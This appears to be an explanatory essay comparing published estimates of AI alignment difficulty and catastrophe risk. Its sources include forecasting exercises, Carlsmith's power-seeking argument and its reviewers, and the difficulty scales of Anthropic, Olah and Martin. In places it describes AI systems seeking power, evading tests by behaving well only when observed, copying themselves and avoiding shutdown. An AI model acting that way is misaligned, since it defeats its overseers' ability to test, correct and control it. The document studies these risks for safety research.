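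The strict definition doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. When the institute asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median 1%. The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. Over that period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics a 30% chance to at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a large fall in well-being. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

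Some of the sceptics' reasons for estimating a lower risk are unrelated to alignment, so someone could share them and still think alignment is very hard. The sceptics thought that advanced robots were a long way off and that it would be very hard to kill everyone. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

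### The disagreements about alignment that remained

The participants also disagreed about alignment. The sceptics argued that testing, research and imperfect but good guardrails would probably keep AI under control. One participant in the concerned group pointed out that many very competent people had worked on the technical problems and made very limited progress, which suggested that the problems were difficult.

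Four of the questions show how differently the groups would react to the same news. At the start, the median risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the sceptics. The last two columns give the median risk if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (concerned) | Chance of event (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
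|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have thought carefully about alignment mostly agree that a solution should work in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| A language model never describes violence, whatever the input, and theory explains why | 10% | 5% | 8% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |

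The first row is the exercise's closest measure of difficulty. The median forecast in both groups was a 5% chance that alignment would be solved in principle by 2030. But the concerned group thought this solution would remove most of the risk, while the median sceptic thought it would remove none. If the two groups had been asked only about the chance of solving alignment, they would have appeared to agree.

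Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether anyone had found a solution. The reactions may partly reflect how much each side trusts those experts. The sceptics didn't place much weight on alignment researchers in general. Of the nine who answered the question about the five named researchers, seven wouldn't change their estimates if those researchers became less worried. One sceptic said the researchers thought very differently and their current arguments weren't convincing, so it wasn't clear that a change in the researchers' views should count for much.

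The question about copying and shutdown did the most to bring individual participants together. Take a pair in which the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance that the evaluators find them, so the expected gap is

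$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

Learning the answer to the exercise's best question would thus bring this pair only about one point closer on average, mostly because the concerned participant would worry less if nothing alarming turned up by 2030. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published an article on the exercise, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

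The question about a solution in principle also shows why forecasting questions about alignment are hard to write. Nobody can settle it by looking up a number, so a group of people has to decide, and forecasters are partly predicting that group's opinion. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, would need similar judges for a question about whether alignment will be solved before AGI. Forecasts on that question would depend on both how hard forecasters expect alignment to be and when they expect AGI.

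### Why a good record may not carry over

Superforecasters usually have the better forecasting record, but that isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because most of the research behind their reputation covers geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions about slow-moving political trends over 25 years, but were much less accurate than they were over two years. Nobody yet knows how accurate people are when they forecast 75 years ahead about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

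Very small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose one forecaster puts each of a hundred unrelated disasters at 0.1% and another puts each at 1%. If the higher figure is right, the chance that none of the disasters happens is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

If one forecaster puts the risk of disaster at 0.1% on each of a hundred independent questions and another puts it at 1%, the chance of seeing no disasters is about 90% if the first is right and 37% if the second is. A hundred questions without a disaster would therefore give us only modest evidence about which forecaster to believe. A single question about AI gives us far less. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics will have the better score, but there would be an 80% chance of that even if the concerned group's 20% estimate were exactly right.

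In the paired exercise, several of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-range questions, so track records didn't clearly distinguish the two sides. Because the institute chose sceptics who already put the chance of extinction below 1%, their median can't be quoted as the view of superforecasters in general. The tournament's 0.38% is a better measure of that view.

A good forecaster often starts from how frequently similar things have happened, and both groups had a precedent. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, after a more intelligent one arrived. Forecasters can learn to look for precedents by predicting elections and wars, but that experience doesn't show which of these two fits AI.

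Forecasts of AI itself are more relevant, and there the superforecasters' record is mixed. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, the superforecasters by about ten years. This is only one question, and it is about what AI can do rather than whether people can control it, but it counts against assuming that people who forecast geopolitics well will also forecast AI well.

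The specialists have no record on alignment either, and a superforecaster's distrust of long chains of argument may well be useful here. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect better evidence. Since June 2025, it has asked a panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters new questions about AI every month. The first three rounds covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, so they contain no estimate of catastrophe, though the institute said it would include some questions about risk later. The two groups gave mostly similar forecasts, and where they differed, the experts expected somewhat more progress. If the groups keep agreeing about the next few years, scoring those forecasts won't show which of them is right about 2100.

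## Reading a probability that alignment is hard

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith assigns a separate probability to each of his six premises, including one about how hard alignment is. More than thirty other people have given their own probabilities for his argument, so readers can see how much a person's estimate of difficulty affects their estimate of the outcome.

### The six premises

In Carlsmith's scenario, AI systems seek power in ways their designers didn't intend, and by 2070 humanity has permanently lost control to them. Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true.

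| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build the systems in question | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Difficulty | Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
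| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probability that all six are true is the product of the last column:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%$$

He published this estimate in 2021 and later raised it. Even in 2021, he would have added a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one that begins when somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the estimate ranged from roughly 1% to 40%.

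Since the 40% assumes the first two premises, the chance that all three are true is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40, or about 21%.

The condition about incentives makes a difference. In a shorter version of the argument, with only three premises, Carlsmith leaves it out and lowers the difficulty figure to 35%, because without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. He gives strong incentives an 80% chance, so the two figures imply a probability *x* for the case where incentives are weak:

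$$0.80 \times 40\% + 0.20 \times x = 35\%, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 15\%$$

His figures are too rough to make the 15% reliable, but they show that his answer depends on the market for AI as well as the technical problem.

### The kind of system Carlsmith means

Carlsmith writes about what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks, which might be scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make plans using a model of the world that includes the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

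AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but doesn't qualify, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it uses the plan to choose actions that further some objective. Several simpler systems can qualify together. Carlsmith imagines a company where one system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. Together they pursue the company's long-term profit, though none of them does so alone.

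An APS system does not have to match people at everything, and Carlsmith admits his definition includes some systems too weak to threaten anybody. Someone who thinks weak systems will be easy to align and far more capable ones nearly impossible to align must give a single probability that covers both.

### What "much harder" compares

Suppose it takes ten years to build an APS system that never seeks power in unintended ways. If developers can build a misaligned one in a year, and it passes their tests and makes money, the difficulty premise is true. But the premise could be false, even though alignment takes ten years, if every misaligned system behaves so badly in testing that nobody would use it. So someone who thinks alignment requires an enormous effort can still give the premise a low probability, because they expect misaligned systems to be obviously unfit for use.

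The premise also covers only one kind of misalignment, power-seeking. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns but, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This system is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it doesn't count as power-seeking because it isn't trying to take control of more computers or to stop people from switching it off. Someone who expects faults like this to be widespread and power-seeking to be rare should give the premise a low probability.

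The premise concerns what Carlsmith calls "practical" alignment, which covers only the inputs a system actually receives. Developers can therefore achieve it partly by limiting what a system can do, monitoring it closely and controlling where they use it. Carlsmith expected "full" alignment, which covers any physically possible input, to be very difficult. He found the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge, which is largely why his estimate was 40% and not much higher.

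### The reasons behind the 40%

Developers using current machine learning methods search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly choosing the systems' objectives or understanding them in depth. Tests can mislead developers, because a system that understands it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Carlsmith cites a simple case from a simulation of evolution, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tested how fast each mutated digital organism replicated in an isolated environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to evade it some of the time.

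Mistakes with a capable system may also be harder to recover from than mistakes with a bridge or a rocket, because a system that is gaining power becomes harder to stop. This leaves developers less room to learn by trial and error.

On the other hand, Carlsmith thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many faults before deployment. Successful deception is quite a specific behaviour, because a system has to care about being deployed, stand to gain enough from it and avoid detection by people looking for deception. He also pointed out that fifty years is a long time for research to make progress.

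These arguments rest on the claim, also made in Russell's passage, that capable systems tend to gather power and resources. Researchers at OpenAI saw a rudimentary version of this when they trained AI players for hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. They rewarded the players only for hiding or finding, but the players learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This is weak evidence about more advanced systems because nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour, whereas developers of APS systems presumably would try to.

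### The reviewers' answers

Twelve reviewers of the report made their own estimates public. One of them, Nate Soares of MIRI, published his review together with Carlsmith's replies as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report and forecast the arrival of AGI and its risks. Twenty-one superforecasters took part, and in May 2023 Good Judgment took the median of their answers to each question.

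| Respondent | Difficulty premise | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% |
| 21 superforecasters (medians) | 58% | 1% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 9% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% |
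| Eli Lifland | 75% | 30% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 2% |
| Soares | 95% (three-premise version) | more than 77% |

The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous academic computer scientist, gave no figure for difficulty and put the overall risk below 0.001%.

Thorstad's 0.1% probably reflects his doubts about power-seeking more than his view of how difficult the technical research is. In his review, he wanted a more positive argument that misaligned systems would seek power. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the mathematical results that people use to support that claim. Someone who doubts that systems will seek power has little reason to think it will be much harder to build systems that don't. Garfinkel was also sceptical of the claim as Carlsmith states it, and thought it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that don't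 seek power.

Wallace's 30% probability that alignment is hard assumes that APS systems are feasible, and he gave that only a 10% chance of being true by 2070. He also suspected that people will need to understand an AI system's goals before they can build an APS system. If he is right, people will have made progress on alignment by the time they can build one. His 30% would then apply to a world with better science than ours, and it doesn't show what he thinks researchers could do with today's knowledge.

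Soares's 95% comes from the three-premise version, which assumes only that APS systems are feasible, so it should be compared with Carlsmith's 35%. When Soares made quick estimates for all six premises, he put difficulty at 90%, which should be compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

Soares expects alignment to be too hard to finish between the time one team builds a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one, though he doesn't think it has to be harder than anything people have done before. He also expects companies to deploy systems that don't look especially safe, for example because a rival government already has a copy of the code. His 95% therefore reflects a short deadline and careless developers as well as the difficulty of the problem, which may be only moderate. In his replies, Carlsmith expected researchers to have years to work with systems advanced enough for them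 to learn something about the real problem. He also gave some weight to the possibility that systems mostly do what their developers train them to do.

### Changing only the answer on difficulty

The other five of Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 12.8%. If *d* is the probability of the difficulty premise, the overall risk is therefore

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \approx 0.128 \times d$$

Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with Garfinkel's 15% gives about 2%, and replacing it with Soares's 95% gives about 12%, though the second substitution is slightly unfair because Soares was answering the other version. Someone who was certain that alignment is hard but agreed with Carlsmith about everything else would arrive at only 13%.

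Raising the probability that alignment is hard from 15% to 95% multiplies the risk by about six. Soares's overall figure is nearly 200 times Garfinkel's, so most of the difference between them comes from the other premises.

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith both put the probability that alignment is hard at 40%, yet Carlsmith's estimate of the overall risk is ten times as high. Carlsmith gives higher probabilities for timelines (65% against 25%), disempowerment (40% against 20%) and the last premise (95% against 50%), and multiplied together these differences account for the tenfold gap. Aschenbrenner thought that people could correct failures fairly easily in most circumstances. He also thought that the values of systems that escaped correction would probably be only subtly misaligned, and might be better than ours.

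Wallace and the anonymous engineer show the opposite pattern, since both put the overall risk at 2% even though one gives the difficulty premise 30% and the other 80%. Wallace doubts that anyone will build the systems in time, but he sees a 95% chance of a high-impact failure if they exist and alignment is hard. The engineer is 90% sure that the systems will be feasible but gives a high-impact failure only a 10% chance.

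### Where people expect the danger to be stopped

Several respondents think alignment is probably hard but catastrophe is very unlikely. The rest of their answers show what they expect will prevent it.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Anonymous engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 80% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% | 10% |
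| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 90% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Stated overall risk | 5% | 1% | 2% |

The engineer expects people to stop the danger before misaligned systems do $1 trillion of damage, mainly because the engineer is optimistic that warning shots, smaller failures that alert people to the problem, will lead to corrections. The engineer also thinks developers might need better control over an AI system's decisions to make it more capable, in which case commercial pressure would favour some of the work that safety needs. But if a high-impact failure does occur, the engineer sees a 90% chance that it would grow until humanity loses power.

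The superforecasters' low estimate comes mostly from the later steps of the argument. They give a 25% chance to a high-impact failure, a 5% chance that such a failure would permanently disempower humanity, and a less than 50% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. These three answers multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Their first three multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, so they are more pessimistic than he is about whether the world will face a hard alignment problem by 2070. If they had been certain that alignment is hard, the product of their six answers would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.4%.

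The tournament's extinction forecasts don't show whether superforecasters think alignment is easy. They gave catastrophe a low probability mostly because they expect people to contain alignment failures.

Whether they are right depends on how societies respond to warning shots. Soares thinks there will be few, because he expects AI systems to go quickly from being unable to cause a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any they get. He cites COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars but which he predicted would not lead governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but replied that nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had caused a strong public reaction despite doing much less damage. He thought a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people could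 lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such an attack might be enough, but thought a system was very unlikely to be capable of that much harm and no more.

These disagreements are about institutions and how quickly AI improves, not how hard it is to align an AI system. They account for much of the difference between the overall figures.

### How the superforecasters' answers can give both 0.2% and 1%

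The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate of the overall risk is five times as high. The median answer to each question can come from a different person, so the product of the medians may not match anybody's view. The gap therefore doesn't mean that any of the superforecasters made a mistake.

Suppose three forecasters answer two questions, with the second conditional on the first. One says 90% and 10%, another says 10% and 90%, and the last says 10% and 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives overall probabilities of 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median answer to each question is 10%, and the product of those medians is only 1%. With other answers, the product of the medians can be higher than the median overall probability.

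Respondents could also give an overall probability that differed from the product of their own answers. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. Some superforecasters may have made similar adjustments, especially since Good Judgment asked them about the possible bias from multiplying many stages. The medians alone don't show how much of the gap comes from such adjustments and how much from taking medians.

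The 1% figure better represents the superforecasters' view of Carlsmith's scenario, because it summarises their answers about the whole scenario. The 0.2% figure is useful only for seeing which premises lower the risk.

### The objection to multiplying

Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid. The objection to doing so is that people tend to supply probabilities that are too low, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. They may not revise their views enough when told to assume the earlier premises, may forget other routes to the same outcome, and may avoid very high probabilities because those seem overconfident.

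Soares thinks this happened in Carlsmith's report. If a person tries to look reasonably uncertain and gives each of *n* premises about 50%, the result is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Assigning 50% to each premise gives about 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that this figure came mainly from the multi-premise format. Soares's own estimates fell from 77% with three premises to 69% with six. He made both quickly, so the drop is only weak evidence, but it is in the direction he predicted.

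The effect can be large when the premises share a cause. Suppose it is equally likely that the world is competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that there are three safeguards. In an incompetent world each safeguard fails with 90% probability, and in a competent world each fails with 10% probability. Before anything happens, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. Someone who multiplies 50% three times gets 12.5%, but the true chance that all three fail is

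$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 36.5\%$$

If one safeguard fails, the world is probably incompetent, so the chance that the next one fails should rise to 82%, and after two failures to 89%. Using 50%, 82% and 89% gives the right answer, but few people would raise their estimates that far by intuition. Soares gives an example from politics, in which the forecaster Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination by breaking his path into stages. A candidate who gets through the first few stages is probably good at campaigning, so he is more likely to get through the rest.

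Carlsmith had anticipated part of this, and in the report he reformulated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. This isn't an independent check, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and, as he acknowledges, had grown used to thinking in six premises. He also restated the argument as a list of ways things could go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that only one item on that list has to be true for humanity to be safe, so giving each item a moderate probability produces a high chance of safety for the same reason that giving each premise one produced a low chance of catastrophe.

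Soares proposed testing the number by making survival depend on several conditions. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research community that takes alignment seriously. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which weren't Soares's own estimates, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but pointed out that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem.

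More broadly, Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that a person wins the lottery and is soon afterwards struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and it would be wrong to raise it just to avoid a fallacy. A good argument has as many premises as the claim requires and states any shared cause as a separate premise. Carlsmith thought three premises were close to the minimum for catastrophe from AI, since advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem and people have to fail to solve it. He also doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up close to half of the risk. But he accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher probability for disempowerment, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI may be one where things are going badly in general.

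Lifland made the related objection that a list of steps towards catastrophe leads people to imagine one system or group of systems causing it, when safety requires that nobody anywhere deploys a system that could. If each of ten developers independently has a 95% chance of avoiding a disastrous deployment, the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A forecaster who pictures one careful company would think of a 5% risk, not 40%. Lifland suggested starting from the conditions that would make humanity safe and asking how likely people are to reach them. Carlsmith replied that a question about reaching a good future would bring in the misuse of AI and many other subjects outside his report, though he agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which no developer deploys systems that could cause a catastrophe. Lifland answered that even a forecaster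 interested only in obvious catastrophes has to ask which states are stable enough to prevent them.

The objection is strongest against the overall figures. Respondents didn't have to multiply anything to answer the difficulty premise, so the number of stages can't have lowered the 40% or the 58% in the same way. Some could still have avoided extreme answers on difficulty because they didn't want to sound overconfident, and respondents may not have thought carefully about what the first two premises imply. Carlsmith's main reply on this point was that the difficulty of alignment seems mostly unrelated to when AI arrives or how well society responds. If so, assuming that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 shouldn't change an answer about difficulty much. Wallace would presumably disagree, because he expects the ability to build such systems to come with an understanding of their goals.

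## Reading a distribution over levels of difficulty

A probability for Carlsmith's difficulty premise covers only one threshold, "much harder". Some researchers instead assign probabilities to several levels of difficulty, because research that would be enough at one level may be useless at the next.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the difficulty of building safe advanced AI as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. The company had found it hard to predict even how near-future systems would behave, so it planned for three scenarios instead of committing to one point on the spectrum.

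In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. Anthropic names reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model supplies much of the feedback itself by applying written principles. The main dangers would then be misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial, focused scientific and engineering effort would prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, or choose its values, so nobody should build one.

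Anthropic's work would depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment is easy, the company might turn to helping policymakers. In the intermediate scenario, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and persuade others to use those methods. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, it would collect evidence that safety techniques can't work and warn others. In a "near-pessimistic" case, the world might halt AI progress while researchers catch up.

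The scenarios mix difficulty with outcome. The optimistic one assumes both that existing techniques are largely sufficient and that safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the techniques are good enough but expects careless companies not to use them has no scenario to choose.

Anthropic gives no probabilities for the three scenarios. A small play-money prediction market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, puts 11% on optimistic, 56% on intermediate, 4% on pessimistic and 29% on no such statement before 2030. These are forecasts of what the company will announce. The pessimistic share may be so low partly because announcing that the problem is unsolvable would be an argument against Anthropic's own business.

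Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until somebody builds a very powerful system. This has an odd consequence for how people should react to good news. Take an invented researcher who starts with 30% on optimistic, 60% on intermediate and 10% on pessimistic. She thinks there is a 90% chance of seeing well-behaved models over the next few years if alignment is easy, and also 90% if it is impossible, because the faults would stay hidden. In the intermediate case, where faults show up along the way, she gives 45%. If the models do behave well, her probability for the pessimistic scenario becomes

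$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.60 \times 0.45 + 0.10 \times 0.90} \approx 14\%$$

Her optimistic share rises from 30% to 43%, but her pessimistic share also rises, from 10% to 14%. Both gains come from the middle.

### Olah's chart

In June 2023 Chris Olah turned this way of thinking into a chart and posted it on Twitter. Its horizontal axis runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible", a fifth level beyond the four that Hubinger discusses. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Each curve represents a camp and is higher at the levels of difficulty that camp considers more likely. One curve is labelled "Anthropic".

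The chart is a sketch without measured values, so readers can't calculate from it how much probability a camp assigns to the Apollo level. Olah's landmarks may also influence where people place themselves.

Roger Dearnaley, who has followed alignment research since 2009, describes the Anthropic curve as highest between the "steam engine" and "Apollo" levels of difficulty, with a second peak near "impossible". An average would hide the second peak.

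### Where people place themselves

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, Hubinger puts his own estimate close to the Anthropic curve. He thinks it is still very possible that alignment is at the Apollo level, and that researchers have seen little evidence against this. He is somewhat sceptical that it is at the P versus NP level, though he thinks it could come close. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he would put the problem at the trivial or steam-engine level.

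Hubinger keeps so much weight on Apollo because of tests that haven't happened yet. He considers three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model. The first is that the opening stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, creates a model with coherent goals of its own. He now gives this a probability of 1–5%, down from 5–10%. The second is that later training brings out a misaligned persona, one of the many characters a model can imitate. This has already happened, but the personas found so far have been easy to catch, often because their bad intentions appeared in the model's written reasoning. He expects more capable models to produce personas that are harder to catch.

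The third worries him most. A model that learns to run a business over a long period gets higher scores for acquiring resources and influence, so training on such tasks could directly reward the behaviour people fear. When he wrote the essay, developers had done little training of this kind. He puts the chance that any one of the three leads to catastrophe below 50%.

Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a similar view in Transformer, where he describes today's work as alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

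Dearnaley wrote in March 2026 that alignment would probably take more work than making steam engines safe and less than the Apollo program. He finds it a little implausible that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but can't rule it out. He excludes "trivial", arguing that researchers have spent 25 years and thousands of person-years on the problem and clearly haven't finished. He guesses that they are about 10–20% done.

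At the hard end, one reader replied to Hubinger that alignment is likely to be much harder than P versus NP, which at least has a possible line of attack, though the creator of that approach has suggested it might take a century. Another critic of the essay wrote that Claude 3 Opus, Hubinger's favourite model for alignment, had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to having values that would turn out as well as an ordinary person's if both had the chance to reflect and learn more. Dearnaley's estimate of progress is at least 100,000 times as high. Dearnaley means the work of a whole field and the critic means the values of one model, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by the difference in definitions alone.

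These people have described their positions in words, without dividing 100% among the five levels. The best-known optimists, such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, and pessimists, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, have also mostly argued in words or given probabilities for single claims. It would be a mistake to infer the pessimists' curves from their overall pessimism. Soares gives the difficulty premise 95%, but he has called it "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from thinking alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. His main complaint is that almost nobody works on the parts he considers central. His curve could peak around Apollo, where Hubinger also puts substantial weight, even though Soares is far more pessimistic about the outcome.

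The published positions differ most clearly at the ends of the chart. Hubinger and Dearnaley both take the middle levels seriously and doubt that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, while the harshest critics think it may be even harder. Dearnaley rules out the easiest level, but Garriga-Alonso is presumably closer to it, since he thinks current strategies will be enough.

### What a level measures

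People who use Olah's chart disagree about what its labels mean. Some think a steam-engine problem is one that takes about as much total effort as the steam engine did, so the axis could be measured roughly in person-hours. Others think the label describes the kind of problem. Engineers would solve a steam-engine problem by tinkering and learning from accidents, whereas P versus NP needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

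Dearnaley tried to put numbers on the first reading. Most of them are rough estimates that he asked language models to make.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| P versus NP, until somebody solves it | 6,000–60,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

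The last row is wide partly because the models' estimates differed. Using the same count of researchers plus further searches, Claude produced estimates from about 4,500 to 12,000, and ChatGPT from 9,000 to 26,000. The comparison between the first two rows is also uneven, because Dearnaley counted only safety work for steam engines but all of rocketry for Apollo.

Even so, the table shows a problem with reading the axis as effort. Measured by effort, P versus NP would sit next to the steam engine, far to the left of Apollo, because only a few mathematicians can work on it. Dearnaley concludes that beyond Apollo the scale no longer measures effort but how badly the field needs a new paradigm, which a government can't simply buy. Someone who moves credence from Apollo to P versus NP may therefore expect less total work, but work that is much harder to speed up.

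His estimates also allow a rough check on his own position. If 10,000 person-years, the middle of his range for alignment, amount to 10–20% of the job, the whole job takes 50,000 to 100,000. That is a few times the effort spent on steam-engine safety and at least 35 times less than Apollo. "Between the steam engine and Apollo" thus turns out to mean quite close to the steam engine, if effort is what counts. (This assumes that the remaining work is no harder per percentage point than the work so far, which people at the hard end of the chart would certainly dispute.)

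Sammy Martin tried another way to make the scale more precise. His *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (July 2023) defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | No special technique, as long as nobody trains for clearly bad goals |
| 2 | RLHF |
| 3 | Constitutional AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
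| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI research assistants |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a system's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that developers can still contain |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how systems generalise |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that replaces deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

At the time, Martin placed the methods that companies used between levels 2 and 3. His levels are easier to argue about than Olah's, because researchers can test whether RLHF is enough for a given system but not whether the system is like a steam engine. The numbers only rank difficulty, so the levels may not be evenly spaced. Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

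The order of the levels is also open to dispute. One reader argued that level 7 should come fourth, since developers who can safely experiment on dangerous systems, and trust the results, wouldn't need the oversight methods at levels 4 to 6. Martin replied that he meant experiments to learn why misalignment happens, not tests that clear a system for release. He also ranks techniques by how many problems they solve, not by how hard they are to develop. If inspecting a model's internal processes turns out to be easier to develop than scalable oversight, a level 6 world would need a stronger technique than a level 4 world but possibly less work.

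Even with clear levels, people have to agree on which system the technique must align. Some want a method that keeps working however intelligent a system becomes. Leike has argued that researchers only need one good enough for a system that can take over alignment research. Someone who accepts Leike's target could put most of their credence on the lower levels while someone who rejects it puts most of theirs near the top, even if they agree about what each technique can do. A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, tries to define the target using the idea of "High Impact Tasks".

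### How an easy problem could still end in disaster

Steam engines became safe only after many had exploded and killed people. The comparison is reassuring if developers can learn from their accidents with AI, but much less so if the first serious accident is too severe to recover from.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, makes this argument with the history of steam vehicles. Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered water pump in 1698, and inventors improved on it for decades. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Pumps had never needed brakes, so Cugnot could have studied every earlier steam device without learning about them. Dickens asks readers to imagine doing Cugnot's job when a single mistake is fatal.

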